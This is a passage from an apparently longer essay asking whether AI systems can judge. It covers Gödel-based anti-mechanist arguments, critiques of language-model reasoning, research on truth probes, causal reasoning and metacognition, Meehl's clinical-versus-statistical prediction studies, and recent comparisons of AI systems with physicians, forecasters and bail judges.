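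Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine. But he admitted that he had no convincing argument for it, according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019). *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) describes a consensus that the either-or conclusion is correct and that nobody has compelling evidence about which half is true.

### Penrose's second argument

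Penrose gives a subtler argument in *Shadows of the Mind* that does not require inspecting F. Suppose F captures all my methods of mathematical proof, or "I am F" for short. I trust my methods, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F", must then also be sound, so G(F′) is true but F′ cannot prove it. Yet I have just worked out that G(F′) is true by assuming that I am F, and F′ should be able to prove whatever I can prove from that assumption. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

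Chalmers thought this argument much better than the earlier ones, but he blamed the contradiction on a different premise, that I know I am sound. He considered any reasoner, computational or not, that can do arithmetic, can reason about its own beliefs and is certain that they are consistent. Gödel's method yields a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". The reasoner can work out that if its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe the sentence, which makes the sentence true. Since it is certain of its consistency, it comes to believe the sentence, and so contradicts itself. The contradiction would arise even for a mind that was not a machine. Daryl McCullough, who suggested the central step to Chalmers, called this "an intrinsic limitation in our abilities to reason about our own reasoning process" in a review quoted in Sarma's *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (2006).

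Penrose replied that the reasoner can trust itself without contradiction if it gives verdicts only on statements that a particular computation never stops, which excludes "I do not believe this sentence". This answers Chalmers's general argument but seems to damage Penrose's own. Penrose needs F′ to be able to use "If I am F, then G(F′) is true", and that isn't a statement about whether a computation stops either.

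Later attempts to make the argument rigorous have faced similar problems. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that the argument needs a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth, which is where paradoxes like "this sentence is false" arise. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory can express the argument straightforwardly. It also constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but only because of a feature so odd that the result is hard to believe.

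### Can arithmetic vouch for itself?

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) raises a new objection to the argument. He argues that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert intended in the 1920s. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof in Peano arithmetic of one formula, "for every x, x does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov instead describes a procedure that takes any proof in Peano arithmetic and constructs a second proof showing that the first does not end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can prove that this procedure always works.

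The procedure measures how complex the formulas in the original proof are, then uses a definition of truth that covers formulas up to that level of complexity. It shows that every line of the proof is true by this definition and that 0 = 1 is not. No single definition covers every level, which is why the separate proofs do not together prove Gödel's formula.

Artemov concludes that machines have no special limitation in reasoning about their own consistency. This weakens Lucas's claim that a machine cannot reflect on itself, but Lucas needed only one truth that F cannot prove, and G(F) is still one. Artemov's result also depends on some human judgement. He describes a trick procedure that checks whether a proof ends in 0 = 1 and, if it does, uses the contradiction to derive whatever is needed. Peano arithmetic can also prove that this trick always works, although the trick gives no reason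 to trust the system. Artemov excludes it by requiring a genuine informal proof behind the procedure, and someone has to decide what counts as genuine. He fairly points out that logicians already use the same kind of judgement when they read Gödel's formula as a statement of consistency.

The original objection to step 5 therefore still seems the stronger reply. The Gödelian argument remains part of current debates, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) includes it in a classification of objections to conscious computers. Other recent work uses Gödel's ideas without trying to separate AI from human reasoning. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), for example, examines limits on AI systems that people trust to be accurate. The logician Martin Davis believed that human brains are as subject to incompleteness as computers are, but he also held, as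 quoted in *Martin Davis* (2025), that Gödel's theorem "has nothing decisive to contribute to the discussion" of whether the mind is a computer.

### From G(F) to the hospital

Even if Lucas was right, the machine would fail on a sentence about whole numbers that no ethics committee or journal editor will ever need. People may see the truth of G(F) through the same understanding they bring to a frightened patient or a flawed experiment, but that claim would need separate evidence, because the theorem concerns only mathematics. Koellner explicitly leaves moral judgements out of his question.

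The argument is also about an idealised mind with unlimited time. A real committee will hear only a finite number of cases. Some program, even if it were just a very long list of cases and answers, would give the same advice on all of them as the committee's wisest member. Gödel's theorem cannot rule that program out, though it would be hard to find before the cases arrive.

If the argument from Gödel's theorem fails, the mind may be a machine. It would not follow that any machine people have built can judge well, because human brains might compute their judgements by a method that engineers never find.

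Lucas hoped that his proof would let people see themselves as "autonomous moral agents" rather than automata whose behaviour is fixed in advance. Someone who thinks that only autonomous agents should make moral decisions might therefore welcome the proof. But they would still have to explain why a moral decision needs an autonomous agent, and a theorem about arithmetic cannot explain that. People may vote without proving that their minds surpass every computer, and the man with chest pain would still have the right to refuse treatment if his brain turned out to be a computer.

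## Do language models judge, or only imitate judgement?

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *Reckoning and Judgment* (2019) that no AI system yet built understood what its answers were about, however well it calculated. He calls what these systems do "reckoning", meaning calculation over representations such as the words in a patient's file. He uses "judgement" to mean careful, impartial thought that fits the situation and rests on ethical commitment. He expects reckoning machines to change the world, but thinks nothing in AI as people now conceive it comes close to judgement.

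### Reckoning and judgement

In a passage quoted in Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, Smith imagines telling a computer to copy a file to the memory stick in slot A. A trickster swaps the stick just before the computer copies the file, so the file ends up on the wrong one. The computer cannot distinguish "whatever is in slot A" from the particular stick the user meant. People can keep track of things they aren't in contact with, and when a description conflicts with the world, they know the description has to change. Smith calls this deferring to the world.

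Suppose a clerk attaches another patient's file to the request for advice about the man with chest pain. The AI system then gives excellent advice about that other patient. A committee member who saw only the file would make the same mistake. But she would know that the file is supposed to describe a man in a bed upstairs, and she would be horrified to learn that it described someone else.

Smith thinks a machine would have to tell objects from representations of them, and the actual from the merely possible or impossible, in order to judge. Things would also have to matter to it. He doubts that larger neural networks would bring this about. Cameras and robot arms would not be enough either, because the computer in his example already has a direct connection to the stick. He sees no current research programme that would lead a machine to judge, though he does not say that only human beings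 ever could.

Part of this can be tested. An AI system with access to hospital records could compare the name on the file with the name on the request, and stop if they differed. Smith could reply that a cleverer trickster would forge the name, and that somebody who cared about the patient would keep looking for ways to check. People can also observe how far a machine keeps checking, but it is much harder to establish whether anything matters to the machine.

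Smith's standard is also very demanding. He admits that people often fall short of it. A tired doctor who fills in a form without thinking about the patient, for example, is only reckoning. Smith gives no method for telling which tasks need judgement and which can be done by reckoning alone, so a hospital could accept his distinction and still not know which decisions it should keep away from machines.

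### A walk on a graph

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the way language models produce text. They describe this process as a walk on a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a token, and each arrow carries the probability that the token it points to comes next. The model writes by stepping from point to point, mostly among phrases and ideas that are common in human writing. They argue that nothing directs the walk towards the truth, so a conclusion is only the place where it stops. On this account, the same process produces true and false statements, and a statement is true only when likely wording happens to fit the facts or something outside the model constrains it.

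The probabilities a language model assigns to the next word after "refuses" depend on all the preceding text, which the model combines through many layers of calculation. For this reason, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) object in *Beyond Epistemia* that it is too crude to describe the model as walking on a graph with fixed paths between tokens. The metaphor could be repaired by letting each point stand for a whole text instead of one token. But it would then fit anything that produces text one word at a time, including a doctor dictating a letter, so it can't show that the model has no beliefs.

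Quattrociocchi and colleagues also divide judgement into seven stages and find what they call a fault line between people and machines at each one.

| Fault line | What people use | What language models use |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The senses and other people | A text prompt |
| Parsing | Perception of a whole situation | Text split into tokens |
| Experience | Memories, intuitions and learned concepts | Statistical patterns among words |
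| Motivation | Emotions and goals | Calculation through the network's layers |
| Causality | Reasoning about causes | Links between parts of the text |
| Metacognition | A sense of how sure they are | Forced confidence |
| Value | Values and real stakes | A prediction of likely words |

They use the term "Epistemia" for when plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. If staff on the ward read a fluent letter about the man with chest pain and act on it, perhaps nobody has considered whether he understood the danger. This can happen even if the letter is correct. A human consultant's letter could have the same effect on a busy ward, but the consultant would at least have evaluated the case. Whether a language model does anything comparable is partly an experimental question.

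### Facts, causes and doubt

According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, nothing inside a model marks the difference between a true continuation and a false one. Researchers have looked for such a difference. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave four small open models sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded the numbers that each layer computed. In the model they studied most closely, this was a list *h* of 4,096 numbers per layer. They adjusted each list by subtracting the average, then searched for a list of weights *w* that would sort true sentences from false ones:

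probability that the sentence is true = σ(w · h)

Here w · h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

The method worked almost perfectly for simple facts, even on sentences that the researchers had held back. Weights taken from early layers reversed true and false for sentences containing "not", so they had probably picked up something about the wording. Weights from the middle layers did not have this problem. The method became unreliable when the model had to keep track of intermediate results, as in a sum with several steps. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examines fourteen models and also finds a real but limited signal. A single direction captures less of that signal when the model has learned fewer of the facts.

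So these models internally distinguish true from false, at least for simple facts they have learned. This falls far short of what Smith means by commitment to the world. The mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature without believing anything about it. Also, the model may not use the signal that researchers can read when it produces an answer.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite experiments in which models did much worse when asked about unseen or hypothetical causal relationships. They take this as a strong sign that the models rely on surface associations. Early models scored slightly above chance on CLADDER, a widely used program that generates yes-or-no questions about causes, but current reasoning models regularly score over 90 per cent.

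Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that these scores mean much. A typical question gives recovery rates with and without a treatment and asks whether the treatment helps. Comparing the two rates can mislead, for instance if doctors mostly treat the patients who are least ill, so the question also explains which factors affect which. When the researchers deleted the background and this explanation, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Comparing the first two numbers gives the right answer to many of the questions anyway. A simple statistical classifier using only superficial features of the text was right 87 per cent of the time. The team thinks the language models probably encountered such questions in training and learned the shortcuts.

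The deletions don't prove this, because a good reasoner who had lost the explanation might also fall back on comparing the two numbers. But models that did well on CLADDER did no better than guessing on CounterBench, a test with a very similar design. That result would be hard to explain if they had learned to reason about causes in general.

Other tests are less discouraging. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for AI systems that analyse data, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 had 81 per cent. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 marked the explanations for sound causal links and coverage of the important mechanisms. GPT-5.5, from the same company as the marker, came top with 65 out of 100. The ranking includes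 no people, so it is hard to say how poor that score is. The evidence on causal reasoning is mixed, but it doesn't support the claim that models can only repeat associations between words.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make their strongest claim about doubt. They write that language models "lack metacognition entirely", meaning that models cannot monitor their own thinking, and that models cannot realise that they do not know something. They also write that "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict", but this confuses predicting a token with making a judgement. A model has to produce a next token, but it can still write "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that such phrases are only words and do not report any inner signal. If so, models should express doubt as often when they are right as when they are wrong.

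Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, survey the experiments and conclude that models' confidence weakly or moderately distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models partly track their own reliability internally but express it badly.

This may not be self-knowledge. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer particular questions, then had them try. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard. But when one model said it could answer and another said it couldn't, the confident one was hardly more likely to do better, once the researchers allowed for differences in overall ability. A model's predictions about itself fit another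 model about as well. On mathematics, some models seemed to predict their own performance better, but only because they tried to solve the problem before replying, without showing it. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge. Such predictions could still be useful in a hospital, for example, and people often find out whether they can do something by trying.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that training ten models to predict their own accuracy made their stated confidence much more informative. On questions similar to the training ones, their confidence tracked whether they were right, but on less familiar questions it tracked only how consistently they gave the same answer. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so a doctor with an unusual patient shouldn't take its confident tone as evidence that it is right.

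### An unequal comparison

Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning about plausible wording, and they agree that a language model has no experience, purposes or responsibility. They object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, a past, and colleagues and institutions that correct mistakes with a text generator alone, without the databases it searches or the people who check its output. Cabitza and Colombo argue that this choice creates much of the gap. Real people often mistake correlation for cause and sound surer than they should, and science is reliable largely because written records, repeated experiments and reviewers catch their errors.

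They also doubt that the seven stages match up at all. They suggest that treating tokens as a poor substitute for perception is like treating the movement of a pen as a counterpart to interpreting the legal argument written with it. Astronomy depends on telescopes even though a telescope does not perceive as an astronomer does.

They would assess the whole practice instead, and describe two clinicians who use the same model. One asks it a question and reads the reply. The other uses a system that finds the relevant passages in an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary, and shows where sources conflict. She must also verify and countersign each claim before it enters the patient's record. The second clinician has much better grounds for what she writes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had considered additions like document search but called them partial mitigations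 that could make a model more persuasive while leaving nobody clearly responsible.

Cabitza and Colombo seem right that reliability depends on the whole arrangement. But this doesn't settle whether the model judges, and in their example the clinician is the one who judges. Researchers could test the model alone by giving it and a doctor the same file and no outside help. They could test the whole arrangement by comparing a committee that uses the model with one that doesn't. The seven-stage comparison gives outside help to only one side.

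### Does a calculation mean anything by itself?

Arendt feared that calculation was replacing judgement. Some philosophers who draw on her, Kant and Hans-Georg Gadamer reply that this cannot happen, because a calculation means nothing until somebody judges what it is for. For example, even a perfect description of the processes inside a traffic light would not explain what a traffic light is.

These philosophers argue that human judgement comes both before and after the calculation. A recipe that asks for a dash of salt leaves the amount to the cook, but whoever programs a cake-baking machine must decide how much salt to add, when and where, and the machine applies those decisions to every cake. With a neural network, people select the data and decide what counts as a good result. Arendt described a prejudice as an old judgement that people carry forward without re-examining it. In this sense,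 the philosophers argue, people can only use an algorithm's output in a prejudiced way, though this need not be harmful. A person judging a new case can question the categories themselves, drawing on a shared tradition and looking ahead to an open future, while an algorithm can only run again on different data. The philosophers therefore want builders to disclose the judgements that went into a system so that its users can reconsider them.

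Their point about salt applies better to software with fixed inputs than to a language model, which can reply that a question about the patient's competence is really about his fear. The deeper difficulty is that people can give a calculation its purpose without anybody judging each result. A hospital could decide once to send the system's recommendations straight to the ward. Each letter would still depend on human practices for its meaning, but nobody would have weighed the case of the man with chest pain. Arendt seems to have feared this kind of replacement.

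### When the process matters

A model whose advice has matched that of the committee's wisest member on past cases may not match it on new ones. If the match always held, the model's workings would make no difference to how patients fared. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. When the researchers used it to predict the forces acting on the planets, the results implied a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this to the difference between Kepler, who described the shape of orbits, and Newton, who found the laws behind them. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the network for a new task that depends on those laws, but not to someone who only needs to know where Mars will be next month.

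The process also matters when somebody asks for reasons. The patient's wife may want to know why the system's advice agreed with her husband, and the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. Liu and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-5 described its own decision process about as well as people describe theirs, which the earlier GPT-4o could not do. So a model's account of its own process can be accurate. An inaccurate account hardly matters when a model produces a proof, because a mathematician can check the proof without knowing how anyone found it. But nobody can check the advice about her husband that way, and if the stated reason is his clear answers but the system actually relied on his age, his wife will challenge the wrong thing.

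Some people also care how a decision is made because they think someone must be able to answer for it. This is a moral claim about who should decide, and no experiment on a model could settle it.

### Predictions and definitions

Some of these claims about language models are predictions that experiments can disprove, such as that models will fail on unfamiliar causal questions or can't tell when they are likely to be wrong. Experiments have already cast doubt on the strongest versions of these predictions. Other claims depend on what people mean by "judgement". If nobody can judge unless the outcome matters to them, and nothing matters to a language model, then a language model doesn't judge, however good its answers become. Whether anything matters to a model is a factual question that researchers can't answer from test scores.

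If judging only means weighing considerations that no agreed rule covers, it does not require caring, and researchers can test for it. They could add the remark about the grandchild to the file and see whether the advice changes in a sensible way. They could also change his name, which should not affect the advice. A model that passed many such tests, on cases unlike those in its training, would be judging in this sense. Gemini's reversal over the broken elbow counts against Gemini, because the facts of the case had not changed.

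People can keep Smith's definition, but then the hospital cannot conclude that a machine's advice will be bad just because the machine cannot judge. Those who prefer the definition would have to show that a system to which nothing matters gives worse advice, a prediction that experiments could refute.

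## Who predicts better, experts or formulas?

Since the 1920s, psychologists have compared the predictions of experienced professionals with those of formulas that add up points. The professionals have seldom been more accurate, even though nothing matters to a formula. These comparisons are the best evidence on whether machines judge worse than people, at least for questions that later events can answer.

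### Meehl's question

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from three Illinois prisons. For each person he counted 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, that experts thought favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists who had the same facts also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call it the earliest such comparison they know of.

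The psychologist Paul Meehl turned such comparisons into a general question in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a parole board or a hospital wants to use a set of facts about someone to predict what will happen to that person. The staff can think the facts over, usually in a meeting, or they can use mechanical prediction, which combines the facts by a fixed formula, with no case-by-case human weighing. Meehl asked which method gets more predictions right.

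Meehl asked how to combine the facts, whatever their source. A formula can include a nurse's impression that a patient seems withdrawn. In 1941 Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. One item was a subjective judgement of whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Wittman also set the weights by judgement, using earlier studies as a guide. Across 343 patients, the scale was right about 81 per cent of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45 per cent.

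By 1954 there were about 20 such studies. After one was later corrected, the formula did as well as the professionals or better in all of them. Extra information did not seem to help the professionals much. In a 1943 study, college counsellors interviewed students, read their personality tests and an eight-page form about their lives, and then predicted their grades. An equation that used only school grades and an aptitude test did about as well for women and better for men.

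Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, on subjects such as medical diagnosis, success in training and parole violations. Each study had to test professionals and formulas on the same cases. The professionals always had at least as much information as the formulas, and usually more. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the professionals in 6 to 16 per cent.

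Many of the other studies were close to ties. In their earlier account of the same research, Grove and Meehl counted the two methods as about equal if the difference in accuracy was smaller than that between 50 and 60 per cent. They found that 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the professionals. The researchers had hoped to find a field where professionals predicted better, but those 8 studies had nothing obvious in common. The professionals' experience made little difference. They did worse relative to the formula when they had interviewed the person, perhaps because it's easy to give a vivid conversation too much weight.

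Formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, so it would be an exaggeration to say they usually predict better. Grove and Meehl count a tie as a win for the formula because it costs less. Meehl once calculated that deciding about a patient in a case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The lower cost is a good reason for a parole board with thousands of cases to use a formula, but it isn't evidence that the formula predicts better.

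### Bias and noise

Formulas seem to predict better largely because people are inconsistent. For a patient who will stay in hospital for 30 days, a doctor might predict 20 days half the time and 40 the other half, depending on mood and on which patient came before. A formula might always predict 36. The doctor's predictions are right on average, but each is off by 10 days, while the formula's are off by 6.

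Statisticians often score predictions by squaring each miss and taking the average, which penalises large misses heavily. The result is the mean squared error, and it has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average miss, and noise is how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. Each miss is the bias *b* plus some scatter *s*, so its square is *b*² + 2*bs* + *s*². The scatter averages zero, so the middle term does too, and the average squared miss is *b*² plus the average of *s*².

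The doctor has no bias and a noise of 10, so the doctor's error is 0² + 10² = 100. The formula has a bias of 6 and no noise, so its error is 6² + 0² = 36. The formula has the smaller error even though its predictions are always wrong in the same direction.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this explanation in 1970. He fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses, which were based on a personality test. Each formula was built only to imitate the clinician, yet it was usually more accurate than the clinician because it copied their general approach without the inconsistency. Grove and Meehl also cite evidence that formulas do remarkably well when they weight all the facts equally, or even when their weights are scrambled at random. In their own collection of studies, carefully weighted formulas did best, but a formula plainly doesn't need careful weighting to compete with an expert.

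The formula does need some information about each patient. If the one in the example always predicted 45 days, its error would be 225 and the doctor would predict much better. A formula can also be right on average but badly wrong about particular patients because it lacks a fact that matters for them, and its score includes those errors.

People can also reduce noise by averaging their predictions. If three doctors like the one in the example predicted independently, the error of their average would be 100 ÷ 3, or about 33, slightly lower than the formula's 36. The predictions have to be independent because in a meeting, the others may follow whoever speaks first and all err in the same direction. The hospital's ethics committee might do better if its members wrote down their views before discussing them.

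### The broken leg

Professionals often object that formulas deal in averages, while every patient is unique. Grove and Meehl respond with the example of a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds. The doctor answers that the patient is an individual and shouldn't want to be treated as a mere statistic. Nobody would be happy with this answer, because the success rate is the best guide the patient has.

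They take one version of the objection more seriously. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, and each group has its own average. Meehl was 75, and an insurer could look up how likely a man of that age was to die within a year. His damaged heart valve raised that probability, and his daily five-mile walk lowered it. A formula cannot include every such fact. Each fact it leaves out may be rare, but a large share of patients may have at least one.

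Meehl's own example was a formula that gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. If somebody then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast, it would be absurd to keep trusting the formula. Like the ethics committee's rulebook, the formula fails in a case that its designers had not imagined.

Professionals who like the broken-leg example tend to find such exceptions too often. A parole board may override a formula because a prisoner seems truly sorry. Grove and Meehl point out that anyone can see a hip cast, and everyone agrees that it rules out a trip to the cinema. The board can be wrong about whether the prisoner is sorry and about whether remorse keeps people from reoffending.

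For yes-or-no predictions, simple arithmetic shows when overrides help. If an expert overrides the formula, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the expert overrides it in *m* cases and is right in a fraction *q* of them. The expert corrects *mq* of the formula's mistakes and spoils *m*(1 − *q*) of its correct answers, so the number of correct predictions changes by

*mq* − *m*(1 − *q*) = *m*(2*q* − 1)

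This is positive only if *q* is more than one half. For example, a board that overrides a formula 100 times and is right 40 times has corrected 40 mistakes and made 60 new ones, though it will probably remember the corrections better than the new mistakes.

Grove and Meehl first conclude that professionals' overrides must usually be wrong, since otherwise professionals would have beaten the formulas. They then notice a gap in this argument. Professionals may disagree with a formula because they have spotted something special, but they may also have weighed the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently that day. These invented figures show how the slips could hide some good overrides:

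| Reason for disagreeing | Cases | Expert right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert spotted something special | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Expert weighed the usual facts differently | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 55 |

This expert does worse than the formula overall. But someone who followed the formula except in the 20 special cases would get 10 more right than the formula alone. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggested that if overriding the formula in special cases proved more accurate, professionals should use the formula and override it only for something as clear as a broken leg.

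The one-half rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. Suppose a formula predicts that a patient will not attempt suicide, and a psychiatrist keeps the patient in hospital overnight anyway. If missing an attempt is nine times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital, such overrides are worthwhile as long as more than one in ten is right. The hospital could lower the level of risk at which the formula gives a warning, but somebody would still have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

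A points formula has no input for a broken leg, but a language model can read about the hip cast in the patient's notes. So experts have this advantage over a language model only when they know something that nobody has written down, such as the remark about the grandchild.

### Doctors and forecasters against AI

Unlike Meehl's formulas, which always give the same answer to the same case, a language model picks its words partly by chance, so it can be noisy as well as biased. Recent tests suggest that the best systems still predict at least as well as experts.

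In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

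*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A second language model has the full case file and gives only the information that each question or test would have revealed. If the real patient never had a test, this model makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was not useful. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

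MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked early on whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser, confirmed it with a cheap test and spent $795. Running several panels and choosing among their diagnoses raised accuracy from 81.9 to 85.5 per cent. Part of that gain may come from cancelling out noise, as with the three doctors, but the extra panels also ordered extra tests.

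The AI system outscored the physicians by too much to dismiss, but the test favoured it in several ways. The physicians typed questions to a computer and never saw a patient. They were generalists, who in practice would send many of the hardest cases to a specialist. In the 2025 version they could not look anything up online, and they scored only 20 per cent. That version also had no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. The new study includes emergency cases, which addresses the complaint that the first set was unusually hard. However, EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes, and Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

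Another 2026 study compared an AI model with physicians on cases of real emergency patients. Early in their care, when doctors knew little, the model named the right diagnosis or a very close one in about 67 per cent of cases, compared with roughly 50 to 55 per cent for physicians, according to a *Science* news report quoted by the website Human Progress. The advantage is smaller than in Microsoft's simulation, but the model was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, so current models might do better.

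Forecasting contests are in some ways a cleaner test, because nobody knows the answers yet, so a model cannot have read them in training. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between AI programs, or bots, and professional forecasters. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions about events in the first five months of the year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer round, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

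The best individual people are still ahead. When Wilson ranked people and bots together, professionals took the top four places. Adding more bots to the team did not help either, since a team of all 274 finished about 12 points behind the professionals. Averaging cancels out mistakes only when the bots make different ones, and many of those bots were presumably less accurate. On a separate benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds a near tie between AI systems and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate from them.

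We can no longer assume that experts predict better than machines, even when the case is described in ordinary prose. Meehl's formulas needed someone to choose and enter the relevant facts, while MAI-DxO generates its own questions. These studies compare people with machines and do not show how well the two perform together.

### The people who stayed in jail

All these tests have an outcome measure, such as whether a parolee reoffends or a forecast event happens. The measure is less clear-cut in diagnosis, because physicians wrote the rules for deciding which answers were close enough to the published one. In bail cases, some outcomes are missing because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

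When the police arrest someone, a judge decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on several years of such cases from New York City to predict who would fail to appear in court if released. But the researchers could check its predictions only for people whom judges had released, because nobody knows whether those who were jailed would have appeared.

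This can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases 60 who seem calm, and 6 of them miss their court date. The judge jails the other 40, who seem agitated, and 20 of them would have missed theirs if released. An algorithm trained on the released defendants will estimate a 10 per cent risk for anyone with this file, but the true figure for all 100 is 26 per cent. If the algorithm then recommends releasing everyone, the judge will seem to have jailed 40 people for no reason, when the judge had noticed their agitation, which was not in the file.

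Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Which judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many people as the stricter judges did. The algorithm prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges had. In a broader simulation, which had to estimate the missing outcomes, it could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates.

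These results are impressive, and the judges were probably making many avoidable mistakes. But they count as mistakes only relative to the outcome the researchers chose. New York law told judges to consider whether a defendant would come back to court. A judge may also have worried about violence, or about a defendant who, if jailed, would lose a job or leave children with nobody to look after them. Kleinberg and colleagues saw this difficulty and checked other outcomes, including violent crime, where the algorithm also did better.

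Checking more outcomes does not settle how much each one matters. Suppose a jail has room for only one of two defendants, and a perfectly accurate algorithm is used to predict what each would do if released. The first has a 30 per cent chance of missing court and almost no chance of hurting anyone. The second has a 10 per cent chance of missing court and a 5 per cent chance of committing a violent crime. Somebody still has to decide how many missed court dates are as bad as one violent crime, and that can't be worked out from the data. Legislators could decide it once for all cases, or a judge could decide it each time.

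### What could score a moral verdict?

Commenting on the emergency-room study, the biomedical informaticist Arya Rao, who did not work on it, said that clinical reasoning "doesn't mean the same thing as moral reasoning", Smithsonian Magazine reports. One difference is that a diagnosis eventually turns out to be right or wrong. It is much less clear what would show that the ethics committee was right to respect the refusal of the man with chest pain.

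Survival is easy to measure. But if the doctors respect the patient's refusal of treatment and he dies, his death shows they were wrong only if keeping him alive mattered more than letting him choose, which is the question the committee had to answer. If advisers were scored on survival, one who always recommended treatment would probably score best, even though they would never respect a refusal.

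The hospital could ask the man a year later whether it had done the right thing, but it would face the same problem as the bail researchers, because nobody could ask him if the doctors had left him alone and he had died. If they had treated him by force and he was now grateful, his gratitude would count for something, but it would not prove that they had been entitled to do it, since people can be glad about the results of an act that wronged them.

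Mugu and colleagues treated the judgements of a panel of physicians as the correct answers when scoring their models, so no model could beat the panel. It might be better to use the verdict that people would reach after much more argument and experience. Most people now think that the many educated defenders of slavery were wrong, so moral opinion can improve greatly. But people usually reach that verdict too late for it to be used to score anyone's advice, and treating later opinion as the right answer assumes that opinion has improved.

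Researchers need to know the right answer to measure bias, but they can measure noise without it by presenting the same case twice. They could give the committee a case in March and again in September with the names changed, and check whether the verdict changed. They could run the same test on a language model. If the model's verdicts varied less than the committee's, that would count in its favour, since two patients in the same situation should not get different advice because of the date.

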